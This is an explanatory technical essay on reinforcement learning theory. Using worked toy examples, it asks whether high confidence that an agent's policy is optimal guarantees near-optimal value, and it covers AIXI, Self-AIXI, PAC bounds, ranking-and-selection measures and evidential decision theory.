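# Does believing that an agent follows an optimal policy guarantee near-optimal behaviour?

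## Policies, values and what it means to believe an agent is optimal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies agents that learn to act from rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how things are going. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and a policy is optimal when no other policy would earn more reward on average. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the policy and the agent's surroundings, not on what anyone believes about it. A user of the agent, a rival in a game or the agent itself may believe that the policy is optimal. The question in the title is whether a strong enough belief of this kind guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as it could. "Optimal" and "believe" each have several senses here, so both need to be defined first.

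### Histories, policies and values

The definitions below mostly follow Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which allows for very general environments, including ones with traps an agent cannot escape. At each time step t, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. A history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. An environment ν gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and action. The letter μ stands for the actual environment, which the agent usually does not know.

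One example is "sink or swim", which Wyeth (2025) presents in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* and credits to the pseudonymous writer Diffractor. An agent on one island would like to be on another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown, and it would much rather stay at home than drown. Suppose it has one chance to jump in. At the first step it stays or jumps, and if it jumps, it swims or sinks at the second step. The reward is 0.6 for every step on the home island, 0 for the step of jumping in, 1 for every step from the swim onwards, and 0 for every step after drowning.

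To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes each reward count for a little less than the one before it. The value of policy π in environment ν is then

V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the average over the histories that π and ν produce together. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.6. Jumping and swimming is worth 0.9, because the agent gives up the reward of the first step and gets the full reward ever after. Jumping and sinking is worth 0.

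Value can also be calculated from a later history onward. The action-value Q of an action is the value of taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. Jumping has an action-value of 0.9 if the agent's policy is to swim once in the water, and 0 if its policy is to sink.

A policy covers every history, including those that never come about, so the story has four deterministic policies and not three:

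| On the island | In the water | Value |
|---|---|---|
| jump | swim | 0.9 |
| jump | sink | 0 |
| stay | swim | 0.6 |
| stay | sink | 0.6 |

The last two policies produce the same behaviour and earn the same value. They differ only in what the agent would do in the water, which it never enters under either policy. Histories that a policy reaches are on-path for that policy, and histories that it never reaches are off-path. The terms come from game theory, where the "path of play" is the full course of a game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) lists game-theory equivalents for other terms, such as "strategy" for "policy" and "player" for "agent". The distinction matters for learning because an agent that always stays at home collects plenty of evidence about life at home but none about what it would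 do in the water.

### Optimal and nearly optimal

A policy is optimal in an environment if it achieves the highest value that any policy can achieve there, and ε-optimal if its value is at most ε below that maximum. In the story, the first policy in the table is optimal, and the two policies that stay are ε-optimal for any ε of 0.3 or more.

Leike's definitions are stricter because they require the best value, or a value within ε of it, after every history and not only at the start. For exact optimality, the difference matters only on histories the policy never reaches, since Leike notes that a policy with the best possible value at the start also takes optimal actions on every history it reaches. If the reward for life at home were raised from 0.6 to 0.95, both of the policies that stay would have the best value at the start, but under one of them the agent would still drown if a wave swept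 it off the beach. Leike's definition excludes that policy, even though it is optimal when judged only by its value at the start.

An ε-optimal policy can also behave badly after histories that do occur. Suppose the agent meets a current in one crossing out of a hundred. It could swim through the current, but its policy is to swim in still water and freeze in a current. Its value at the start is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is 0.009 below the best possible. When it meets the current, its value from that moment is 0, where it could have been 1. A small shortfall at the start is therefore compatible with a total loss later, as long as the later history is rare enough. Below, values are measured from the start unless a history is named.

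### Beliefs about the environment

An agent that does not know its environment can assign probabilities to many candidates, and these probabilities are its belief. The agent begins with a prior, which gives each candidate environment ν a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes w(ν) as the agent's credence in hypothesis ν. The weighted average of the candidates' predictions is itself a kind of environment, which the literature calls the mixture and writes as ξ. After each new percept, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the candidates that gave the percept a high probability and lowers the weight of the rest. The revised weights are the posterior.

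Suppose our swimmer cannot tell whether the sea is calm or hides a current that drowns everyone who jumps in, and its prior gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates, so jumping in and swimming is now worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Staying is worth 0.6 in either sea, so it is optimal in the mixture. Before choosing, the swimmer sees a log drift across to the far island, which happens with probability 0.9 in a calm sea and 0.3 in a deadly one. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the calm sea rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Jumping is now worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, so it becomes the optimal choice.

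If the sea was calm all along, the agent that stayed because it had not seen the log was optimal under its beliefs, ξ, but 0.3 short of optimal in the actual environment, μ. A claim that an agent is optimal therefore has to specify the environment. Uncertainty can also lower the value an agent can expect. The best values in the two seas are 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.75 under the prior, but the best value in the mixture is only 0.6 because the agent has to pick one policy for both seas. Leike proves that the best value in a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the best values in its parts.

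Beliefs about policies can be modelled in the same way. An observer, or the agent itself, can assign prior weights to a list of candidate policies, average their predictions into a mixture policy (written ζ in the literature), and update the weights as it observes the agent's actions.

### AIXI, and agents with beliefs about themselves

The standard ideal in this field is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its mixture ξ covers every environment that a computer program could generate (strictly, a slightly wider class, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), and its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. At every step, AIXI finds the policy with the highest value in ξ over the whole future and takes the action that policy prescribes. No computer can run AIXI, and an unlucky prior can make it behave very badly, but theorists use it as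 a model of how an agent with unlimited computing power would act under uncertainty. AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent of this type to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game only through the controller and doesn't need to think about himself.

An agent that plans in this way needs no beliefs about its future actions, because it will choose them itself. Theorists still had several reasons to give agents such beliefs, one of which was to reduce the computation that planning requires. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) point out that a pure planner in an uncertain world has to search again after each observation and discards the work of the previous search. Practical systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, avoid some of this waste by training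 a network to predict the good actions that the search has found, so the system in effect predicts its own improved choices. Catt and colleagues turned this idea into an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, which keeps a mixture over its own policies as well as a mixture over environments.

Wyeth's reason is that an agent might not control its future actions. In his example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its circuits and make it misbehave. AIXI in the robot's place would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it plans its own actions and never predicts them. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn from its past behaviour that it misbehaves there.

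*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the presence of other agents. If others form beliefs about what I will do, an accurate model of them has to include me. AIXI's hypotheses cannot include such a model, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own mixture. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses. The paper adds that current foundation models, the large networks behind today's AI agents, already predict actions and percepts in one stream. The paper's agents therefore hold a joint belief, a single distribution over whole histories, whereas Self-AIXI holds separate beliefs about policy and environment. Under a joint belief, an action can be evidence about the world. If agents built like the swimmer tend to jump only when the sea is calm, then its jumping raises the probability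 that the sea is calm.

Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill to show how self-knowledge can cause problems. An agent that is certain it will take the five assigns probability zero to taking the ten. If it computes each action's expected payoff by conditioning on that action, as is common, it divides by zero when it evaluates the ten. A little uncertainty about its choice prevents this, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent may still have unreasonable expectations about the action it almost never takes.

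### Four claims in one sentence

"We believe that the agent follows an optimal policy" can mean at least four things. Below, "nearly certain" means a probability of at least 1 − δ for some small δ, so the belief is concentrated. Here δ is a probability, whereas ε is an amount of value.

- (a) An observer predicts that the agent will follow a particular policy π, and π is optimal.
- (b) Someone is nearly certain that the agent's policy, whatever it is, is optimal.
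- (c) The agent is nearly certain that it will itself follow an optimal policy.
- (d) The agent is nearly certain which policy it will follow, and it is right.

Claim (a) concerns a named rule and the actions that follow from it, and the observer need not know that the rule is good. Predicting an action does not make it happen. An onlooker on the beach may give probability 0.99 to "jump, then swim", but if the swimmer's policy is to stay, the swimmer stays and earns 0.6. In games, each player's expectations do affect play, but through that player's own moves, and the opponent can still do something else. Behaviour influences belief when players learn from what they observe. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues study players who learn to predict one another when their priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies actually in play.

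In (b), the observer believes that the agent's policy is optimal but need not know which policy it is. Suppose the onlooker has no idea whether the sea is calm but knows that the swimmer has studied it for years. He can be nearly certain that the swimmer will make the best choice and still think jumping and staying equally likely. If the observer in (a) is also nearly certain that π is optimal, then he holds a belief of type (b) too. For example, if he gives probability 0.99 to "the agent follows π" and 0.99 to "π is optimal", he must give at least 0.98 to both being true.

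In (c), unlike the other cases, the believer is also the agent that acts, so the belief can affect the choice it is about. Whether jumping looks attractive to the swimmer depends on what it expects to do in the water, and an onlooker's opinion can affect this only if the swimmer hears of it. The standard of optimality also changes, because an agent that does not know μ can judge its policy only by its own beliefs about the environment.

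Claim (d) drops "optimal" and requires the belief to be correct. A swimmer that is nearly certain it would panic and sink, and is right about this and the rest of its policy, satisfies (d) but has no grounds for (c). Wyeth's self-trust theorem, which he has since marked as broken, assumed (d) and also that the agent is nearly certain, and right, about its environment.

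## Probably optimal and nearly optimal are different claims

In claim (b), someone is nearly certain that an agent's policy is optimal. The claim specifies how likely the policy is to be suboptimal, but not how far from optimal it might be. This is true even if the believer is calibrated, meaning that the things they give a probability of 0.99 turn out true 99 times in 100, and likewise for every other probability. Mistaken beliefs about the environment cause further problems, but assuming calibration rules them out here.

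### A bound on the average loss

Call the difference between the best achievable value in the actual environment and the value of the agent's policy there the agent's loss. Let R be the range of possible values, from the worst that any policy could earn to the best. If the policy is optimal, the loss is zero. If it is not, the loss is at most R, and the believer gives this case a probability of at most δ. Therefore

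expected loss ≤ (1 − δ) · 0 + δ · R = δR.

This average uses the believer's own probabilities, so it matches what happens in the world only if those probabilities are sound. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that if the actual environment is a random draw from the prior, a policy's average value under the posterior equals the average value it will earn.

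When values lie between 0 and 1, R is at most 1, so the expected loss is at most δ. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos state this upper bound and a lower bound in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010). In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among several options, called arms, that each give random rewards with an unknown average. If the agent chooses an arm other than the best with probability e, and the second-best arm's average reward is Δ below the best arm's, then the expected loss is between Δe and e.

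The same reasoning applies to the swimmer, whose four policies have values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 in a calm sea. If there is a 1% chance that it follows one of the three inferior policies, its expected loss is between 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is small if only the average matters.

Claim (b) alone guarantees an expected loss of at most ε only if δ is at most ε/R. For ε = 0.01, the believer must be 99% certain if R = 1 and 99.995% certain if R = 200. If the possible loss has no upper limit, no certainty short of 100% is enough.

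### Stay or switch

Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a policy is very probably optimal but worse than acting at random. At every step, an agent can "stay" or "switch". Staying always gives a reward of 0. Switching gives a reward of 1 in world A and −c in world B, which has probability δ. The agent does not know which world it is in. The rewards are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

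Always switching is optimal in world A, so it is optimal with probability 1 − δ. Its average reward per step is

(1 − δ) · 1 − δ · c = 1 − (c + 1)δ.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step switches half the time, so it averages half of this amount. When the amount is negative, half of it is better than all of it. That happens when (c + 1)δ is greater than 1, or equivalently when

c > 1/δ − 1.

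For δ = 0.01, the threshold is 99. With c = 199, the three simplest policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Reward per step in A | Reward per step in B | Probability of being optimal | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always switch | 1 | −199 | 0.99 | −1 |
| choose at random | 0.5 | −99.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| always stay | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The policy with a 99% chance of being optimal has the worst average of the three, and the policy with a 1% chance has the best. Making world B less likely only raises the value of c needed for this reversal. If world B has a probability of one in a million, any c above 999,999 is enough. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent need not care which world it is in if its policy is optimal in every possible world. Their example shows that this is not true if the policy is optimal in only nearly every possible world.

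The δR bound still holds. Rewards range from −199 to 1, so R is 200 per step and δR is 2. An agent that knew which world it was in would switch in A and stay in B, averaging 0.99. Always switching therefore has an expected loss of 0.99 − (−1) = 1.99, just under the bound of 2.

Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 makes the problem harder to see. Switching is then worth 1 in world A and 0 in world B, and staying is worth 0.995 in both. Always switching has an expected loss of just under 0.01, which looks harmless, but rescaling has also shrunk the difference between switching and staying in world A to 0.005. A small ε is reassuring only if it is small compared with the differences that matter to the person relying on the agent. One possible disaster can widen the range of rewards so much that, after rescaling, ε is no longer small compared with those differences.

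The policies in the table also ignore what happened at earlier steps. An agent that sees and remembers its rewards could switch once, continue if it received 1, and stay forever if it received −199. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the value of this cautious policy is 0.99 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 199 = 0.791. In world A it behaves like the policy of always switching, so it too is optimal with probability 0.99. Always switching has a value of only −1 because it keeps repeating a mistake that the cautious policy makes once. Memory does not remove the danger altogether, because even the cautious policy has a negative value if c is above 990.

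Ghosh and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment with pictures of clothing. An agent had to guess the item in a picture until it was correct, losing one point for each wrong guess. They trained the agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a limited set of pictures. On new pictures, it either named the item at once or kept repeating the same wrong answer. They compared it with two variants that differed only in what they did after a wrong first guess. One then guessed at random, and the other worked down its list of answers from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, and they make the same first guess, so they behave optimally on the same pictures. But both variants scored better on new pictures because they lost fewer points after a wrong first guess. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*,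 uses photographs of animals to make the point that even an agent that guesses at random will eventually get the answer, while one that always gives the same wrong answer never will.

### Never optimal, always close

The converse also fails, since a policy can be close to optimal in every possible world without being optimal in any. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the habitat windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. Or it can read a hand-drawn map, which shows the right enclosure unambiguously but may be hard for the robot to interpret.

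Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. In every zoo, the best policy is to go straight to the right enclosure, which is worth 1. Peeking is worth 0.95 in every zoo, so it is never optimal but always within 0.05 of the optimum. Suppose the robot can interpret 90% of new maps. Relying on the map is then optimal with probability 0.9, but its expected loss is 0.1, twice that of peeking. A robot that practises on a fixed set of zoos can learn those maps perfectly, so ordinary training will favour relying on the map. Peeking is better only when the robot might misread a new map.

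In a variant of the stay-or-switch problem, there are two equally likely worlds and two ways to switch. The first gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, and the second gives −2 in A and 1 in B. Staying gives 0 in both. Each way of switching is optimal in one world but averages −0.5 per step across the two. Staying is optimal in neither, yet Ghosh and colleagues show that it is the best an agent without memory can do. Such an agent could be certain that its policy is not optimal in the world it is in and still be right to keep it.

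People often satisfice on purpose, settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) connects this idea with learning guarantees that require only an arm within ε of the best. Someone who wants such an arm may have no use for claim (b), which concerns only whether the choice is exactly optimal.

### How statisticians measure the two

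Statisticians have long had separate names for these quantities. In ranking and selection, an analyst tests a finite set of alternatives, such as factory designs in a simulation, and picks the one that seems to have the highest average performance. The probability of correct selection is the probability that the chosen alternative is truly the best. The expected opportunity cost is the average difference between the true mean of the best alternative and that of the chosen one. Li, Gao and Shi (2022), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures*, define both and note that the opportunity cost accounts for the consequences of a wrong choice as well as its probability. They also give Bayesian versions, calculated from the posterior. The Bayesian probability of correct selection is claim (b) for a single choice, because it is the probability, given the evidence, that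 the chosen option is the best.

Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, write both measures as expected penalties. The penalty for the probability of an incorrect selection is 0 for the right choice and 1 for any wrong one, however bad, while the penalty for opportunity cost is the amount lost. They also define the probability of good selection, which counts a choice as a success if it is close enough to the best.

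Their simplest case allows a direct comparison. One alternative has a known mean of 0, and the other has an unknown mean that differs from it by a gap g. The analyst takes n noisy measurements of the unknown alternative, with a standard deviation of σ, and chooses it if their average is at least 0. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

probability of error = Φ(−g√n/σ), and expected loss = g · Φ(−g√n/σ).

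With σ = 1 and 100 measurements, the formula gives:

| Gap between the alternatives | Probability of choosing the worse one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.460 | 0.0046 |
| 0.075 | 0.227 | 0.0170 |
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.0046 |

The analyst is wrong almost half the time when the gap is 0.01 and about one time in forty-four when it is 0.2, yet the expected loss is the same to four decimal places. The expected loss is greatest at a gap between these two, where the probability of error is about 0.226. It is lower at smaller gaps because each error loses little, and at larger gaps because the analyst is rarely wrong.

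An analyst who has to pay for data may therefore accept a high probability of error. Chick and colleagues work through a case in which each measurement costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000, and the unknown mean has a prior standard deviation of about 45,000. A sample size of 207 minimises the sum of measurement costs and expected losses. If the true gap between the alternatives is only 2,000, this analyst picks the worse one about 39% of the time. Reducing that error to 5% would be worthwhile only if measurements cost less than about a thousandth as much.

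Audibert and colleagues nevertheless say it does no harm to study the error probability alone. Their argument is about how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate. *Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (2024) explains why this works for two arms. The expected loss is the gap times the error probability, and the gap stays fixed while the error probability falls exponentially. The argument is weaker when the gap is uncertain. In *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification*, Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues (2021) average the loss over a smooth prior and find that its main part comes from near-ties, with gaps smaller than √(log T / T) after T samples. For T = 10,000, that is about 0.03. A fast rate of improvement is also little help to someone with a fixed δ who wants to know how large the loss could be.

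Computer scientists make the distinction with two parameters, δ for "probably" and ε for "approximately". *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) calls a bandit algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC, or "probably approximately correct", if with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs an arm whose average reward is within ε of the best. The definition also limits the number of samples. If ε is zero, the algorithm must find the best arm, and a footnote in *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) suggests that "probably correct" would then be the better name. Claim (b) is this narrower kind of guarantee.

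Finding the best arm can take far more samples than finding a nearly optimal one. The simplest algorithm that Even-Dar and colleagues analyse samples each of n arms (4/ε²) ln(2n/δ) times and picks the one with the highest average. With two arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 2,400 samples per arm. To find the better arm with the same confidence when the gap is Δ, they use (8/Δ²) ln(2n/δ) samples per arm. If the gap is 0.001, that is about 48 million samples per arm to avoid a loss of 0.001.

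The two-parameter guarantee allows for near-ties, but it also permits rare, large losses. With probability 1 − δ the loss is at most ε, and otherwise it can be as large as R, so the expected loss is bounded only by ε + δR. In the stay-or-switch example, always switching satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01 but averages −1 per step. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, which keeps R fixed. Where R is large, limiting the expected loss directly is safer, and Chick and colleagues cite selection procedures from 2005 that do so. Such a limit also implies a two-parameter guarantee. Losses are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the expected loss is at most εδ, the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. For example, if the expected loss is at most 0.001, the chance of losing more than 0.1 is at most 1%.

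## Agents that choose by predicting their own later choices

An agent's confidence in its own policy can affect its behaviour only if the agent uses that confidence when it chooses. AIXI does not, but Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed, values each action by what it expects itself to do afterwards. We can therefore make claim (c) precise by asking how well such an agent does when it is nearly certain that it will follow an optimal policy. It does nearly as well as possible if its beliefs about itself and about the environment are separate and it is right about the environment, but it can miss all the reward it could have gained if it holds a joint belief about both.

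### How Self-AIXI chooses

Percepts change only Self-AIXI's weights on environments, and actions change only its weights on policies. If ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h, and ζ(a | h) is the average probability that the candidate policies give to action a, then taking a changes the weight of π to

ω(π | h, a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h).

The agent therefore learns about itself from its own conduct, much as an onlooker would. At each step it makes the following calculation:

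1. It takes one of the available actions, a, and supposes that it performs it.
2. It uses ξ, the mixture of environments, to predict the next percept, and ζ, the mixture of policies, to predict its own next action. It continues like this into the future.
3. It averages the discounted rewards over all these predicted futures, which gives the action-value Q(h, a).
4. When it has done this for every action, it performs the one with the highest action-value and then updates both sets of weights.

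In one-step choice, the agent optimises only its present action and predicts its future ones, although it will later choose each of those by the same calculation.

Suppose the swimmer knows that the sea is calm and gives the four policies these weights:

| Policy | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| jump, then swim | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| jump, then sink | 0.1 | 0 |
| stay (would swim) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| stay (would sink) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

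If the swimmer jumps, only the two policies that jump remain possible, and the probability that it will swim is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Jumping has an action-value of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which is higher than the 0.6 for staying, so the swimmer jumps. Swimming is then worth 1 and sinking 0, so it swims. It earns 0.9, more than the 0.675 it predicted. If the two policies that jump had equal weights, the swimmer would have valued jumping at only 0.45 and stayed.

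One formula in the paper by Catt and colleagues leaves out the update on the action under consideration. With the weights in the table, the swimmer would then use the overall probability of swimming, 0.4, value jumping at 0.36, and stay, earning 0.6. Wyeth and colleagues consider the omission a slip, since it conflicts with the rest of that paper, and their own definition includes the update. An agent that acted out its self-prediction, by drawing one of the four policies at random with the weights as probabilities, would earn 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.63 on average. The swimmer that updates earns more than this, but the swimmer that does not update earns less. The guarantee derived below requires an agent to do at least as well as its self-prediction.

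### The convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, judged by the agent's own beliefs about the environment. Let πₛ be Self-AIXI's policy and let h be the history after t steps. The theorem states that

E[ V*(ξ | h) − V(πₛ, ξ | h) ] → 0 as t → ∞,

where V*(ξ | h) is the best value that any policy can achieve in ξ from h onwards, and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the actual environment. With rewards bounded and discounted geometrically, as in the definition of value used so far, the theorem has three further assumptions:

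- The candidate environments include the actual one, with a positive weight.
- The candidate policies include πₛ itself, with a positive weight. Catt and colleagues give no example of such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its shortfall is not much larger after the actions it rejects than after those it takes. The statement of the theorem omits this assumption, but the proof relies on an earlier theorem that includes it.

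The proof first shows that ζ learns to predict the agent's actions, because πₛ is among the candidates. Once ζ and πₛ agree, choosing the best single action can improve only slightly on following ζ, since otherwise the agent's actions would still differ from ζ's predictions. The proof then uses the off-policy assumption to show that if no single action would help much, no other policy would either.

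Two more theorems concern the value that Self-AIXI earns in the actual environment. The first shows that this value comes to match AIXI's, provided that ξ also learns to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI were in control. The second shows that if some sequence of policies learns to be optimal in every candidate environment, Self-AIXI learns to be optimal too, provided that ζ is always worth nearly as much as those policies. This last condition resembles claim (c), since it requires the agent to expect good behaviour of itself after every history. Catt and colleagues have not found an interesting case that satisfies it.

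Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions behind the original convergence proof unjustified and replace the one about off-policy behaviour with a change to the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ, so it never completely stops trying any action. They also show how local and overall shortfalls are related. Let the one-step gap be the amount by which the best single action, followed by the agent's usual policy, beats the usual policy. The overall shortfall now is at most the one-step gap plus γ times the average shortfall one step later, if the agent takes the action where it falls furthest short of the optimum. If the one-step gap is at most β after every history, repeating this inequality bounds the overall shortfall by

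β + γβ + γ²β + … = β / (1 − γ),

or 10β when γ = 0.9. "Every history" includes those the agent would never reach by its own choice, and random actions are what allow Kim and Lee to control the gap there.

They conclude that this agent's shortfall eventually stays below some ε that depends on τ. For AIQI, a related agent that predicts its own returns without modelling the environment, they show that an exploration rate of τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10 is sufficient. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is at most one random action in a thousand. They still have to assume that the agent's own policy is among the candidates.

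These are all results about the long run. An agent that is already confident in itself at the start needs a different argument.

### Experiments with self-prediction

Catt and colleagues also tested self-prediction in two runnable programs, both based on an existing approximation of AIXI. The programs choose actions by tree search, using a learned model of the environment to simulate many possible futures (500 simulations per step in these tests). In the simulations, MC-AIXI picks its own later actions at random, while MC-Self-AIXI picks them using a model learned from its past actions.

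Each program ran once for 10,000 steps in each of five small games and mazes. At first it took a random action about 20% of the time, and this rate declined towards zero. The average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps were:

| Environment | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased scissors-paper-rock | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
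| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction clearly helped in the last three environments, but Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the first two. They add that the original program can also reach optimal performance with more data and computing time. With only one run per environment, it is hard to tell how much of each difference is luck. Both programs search several steps ahead. The experiments therefore show that a self-model can make search more efficient, but they do not test one-step choice or the theorem's assumptions.

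### What confidence in oneself guarantees

The next result follows from two standard facts and is not a theorem of Catt and colleagues. Suppose the agent knows the actual environment μ, and ζ gives a total weight of at least 1 − δ to policies optimal in μ. Let V* be the best achievable value.

The first fact is that value is linear in a mixture of policies. Following ζ amounts to drawing one candidate policy at the start, using the prior weights as odds, and keeping to it. Wyeth and colleagues connect this equivalence with Kuhn's theorem in game theory. The value of ζ is therefore the weighted average of the candidates' values. The optimal candidates contribute at least (1 − δ)V*, and the others cannot contribute less than zero, so

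V(ζ, μ) ≥ (1 − δ)V*.

The second fact is policy improvement. After any history, the value of following ζ is the average of the action-values, weighted by the probabilities that ζ gives to the actions. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so an agent that takes the best action now and follows ζ afterwards does at least as well as one that follows ζ throughout. The same comparison applies at the next step, and at every step after that. Each replacement of ζ's action by the best one leaves the value the same or raises it, and whatever happens after n steps has a total weight of only γⁿ. An agent that makes the one-step choice every time therefore satisfies

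V(πₛ, μ) ≥ V(ζ, μ) ≥ (1 − δ)V*.

The agent's loss is at most δV*, and so at most δ. An agent that gives an optimal policy a weight of 0.99 loses at most 0.01.

This answers the question in the title with a yes, under these premises:

1. The beliefs are separate. Considering an action may change what the agent expects to do later, but not how it expects the environment to respond.
2. The belief about the environment is correct, including what would follow from actions the agent does not take.
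3. At the start, ζ gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to policies that are optimal in that environment.
4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future.
5. At every step, the agent calculates the action-values exactly, with ζ updated on the action under consideration, and performs the best action. If it only comes within β of the best action-value each time, it can lose up to β/(1 − γ) more.

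The limit on the loss holds even when the agent's belief about itself is false. Suppose the swimmer gives a weight of 0.99 to "jump, then swim" and 0.01 to "jump, then sink", so it is certain that it will jump. Jumping then has an action-value of 0.891. If staying at home is worth 0.895 instead of 0.6, the swimmer stays, although jumping and swimming is still optimal at 0.9. It was certain that it would jump and 99% certain that it would follow an optimal policy, and it did neither. Its loss is still only 0.005, within the limit of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The limit is nearly as low as it could be, because if home were worth 0.8911, the swimmer would stay there and lose 0.0089.

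This result is stronger than the one for claim (b), which bounded only the average loss under the believer's own probabilities and depended on those probabilities being sound. Here the bound applies to the value the agent actually earns, because the agent's doubts about itself affect that value only through the choices they lead to. As with claim (b), the bound becomes δR if possible values span a range of R instead of 1.

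The guarantee also covers only the value from the starting history. Once the swimmer has stayed at home, "jump, then swim" has zero weight, because that policy rules out staying at home. Repeating the derivation from a later history requires δ to be the weight then missing from the policies that are optimal from that point on, which could be all the weight.

With separate beliefs, the loss also stays small if the agent is slightly wrong about the environment. If the agent gives the actual environment μ a weight of 1 − η, every policy's value in ξ is within η of its value in μ. The agent may undervalue the optimal policy by up to η and overvalue its own by up to η, which adds at most 2η to its loss. If δ and η are both 0.001, the loss is at most 0.003.

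### When actions are evidence about the world

Meulemans and colleagues use a single set of weights over what they call universes, each of which describes both how the agent acts and how its environment responds. Their one-step planner chooses actions as Self-AIXI does, but it predicts both its own actions and the environment's responses from this one belief. When it considers an action, it reduces the weight of every universe in which that action was unlikely, so it also discounts what those universes imply about the environment.

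Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give the formula for the resulting predictions in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The formula is still a weighted average of environments, but the weights depend on the agent's actions, so the agent no longer evaluates all its actions under one fixed mixture.

There are good reasons to want such a belief. Meulemans and colleagues discuss an agent that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other 0. If the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability p, whichever choice that is, its expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p from defecting. It should therefore cooperate if p is above 0.75. For an exact copy,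 p is 1, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. An agent with separate beliefs treats the other player's choice as fixed. Defecting earns it 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two such agents defect and receive 1 each.

Philosophers call the first kind of reasoning evidential, because it treats a choice as evidence about the world, and the second kind causal, because it counts only the choice's effects. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines a causal value for policies over many steps and two evidential values, one conditioned on actions and the other on whole policies. Meulemans and colleagues chose to condition on actions, partly because this makes this kind of cooperation possible. They also point out that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions.

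### A tiny probability that decides the choice

The next example breaks the guarantee. An agent makes one choice between A and B. In fact A pays 0.8 and B pays 0, so A is optimal. The agent has a joint belief with two hypotheses:

- With probability 0.999, "I take A and get 0.8".
- With probability 0.001, "I take B and get 1".

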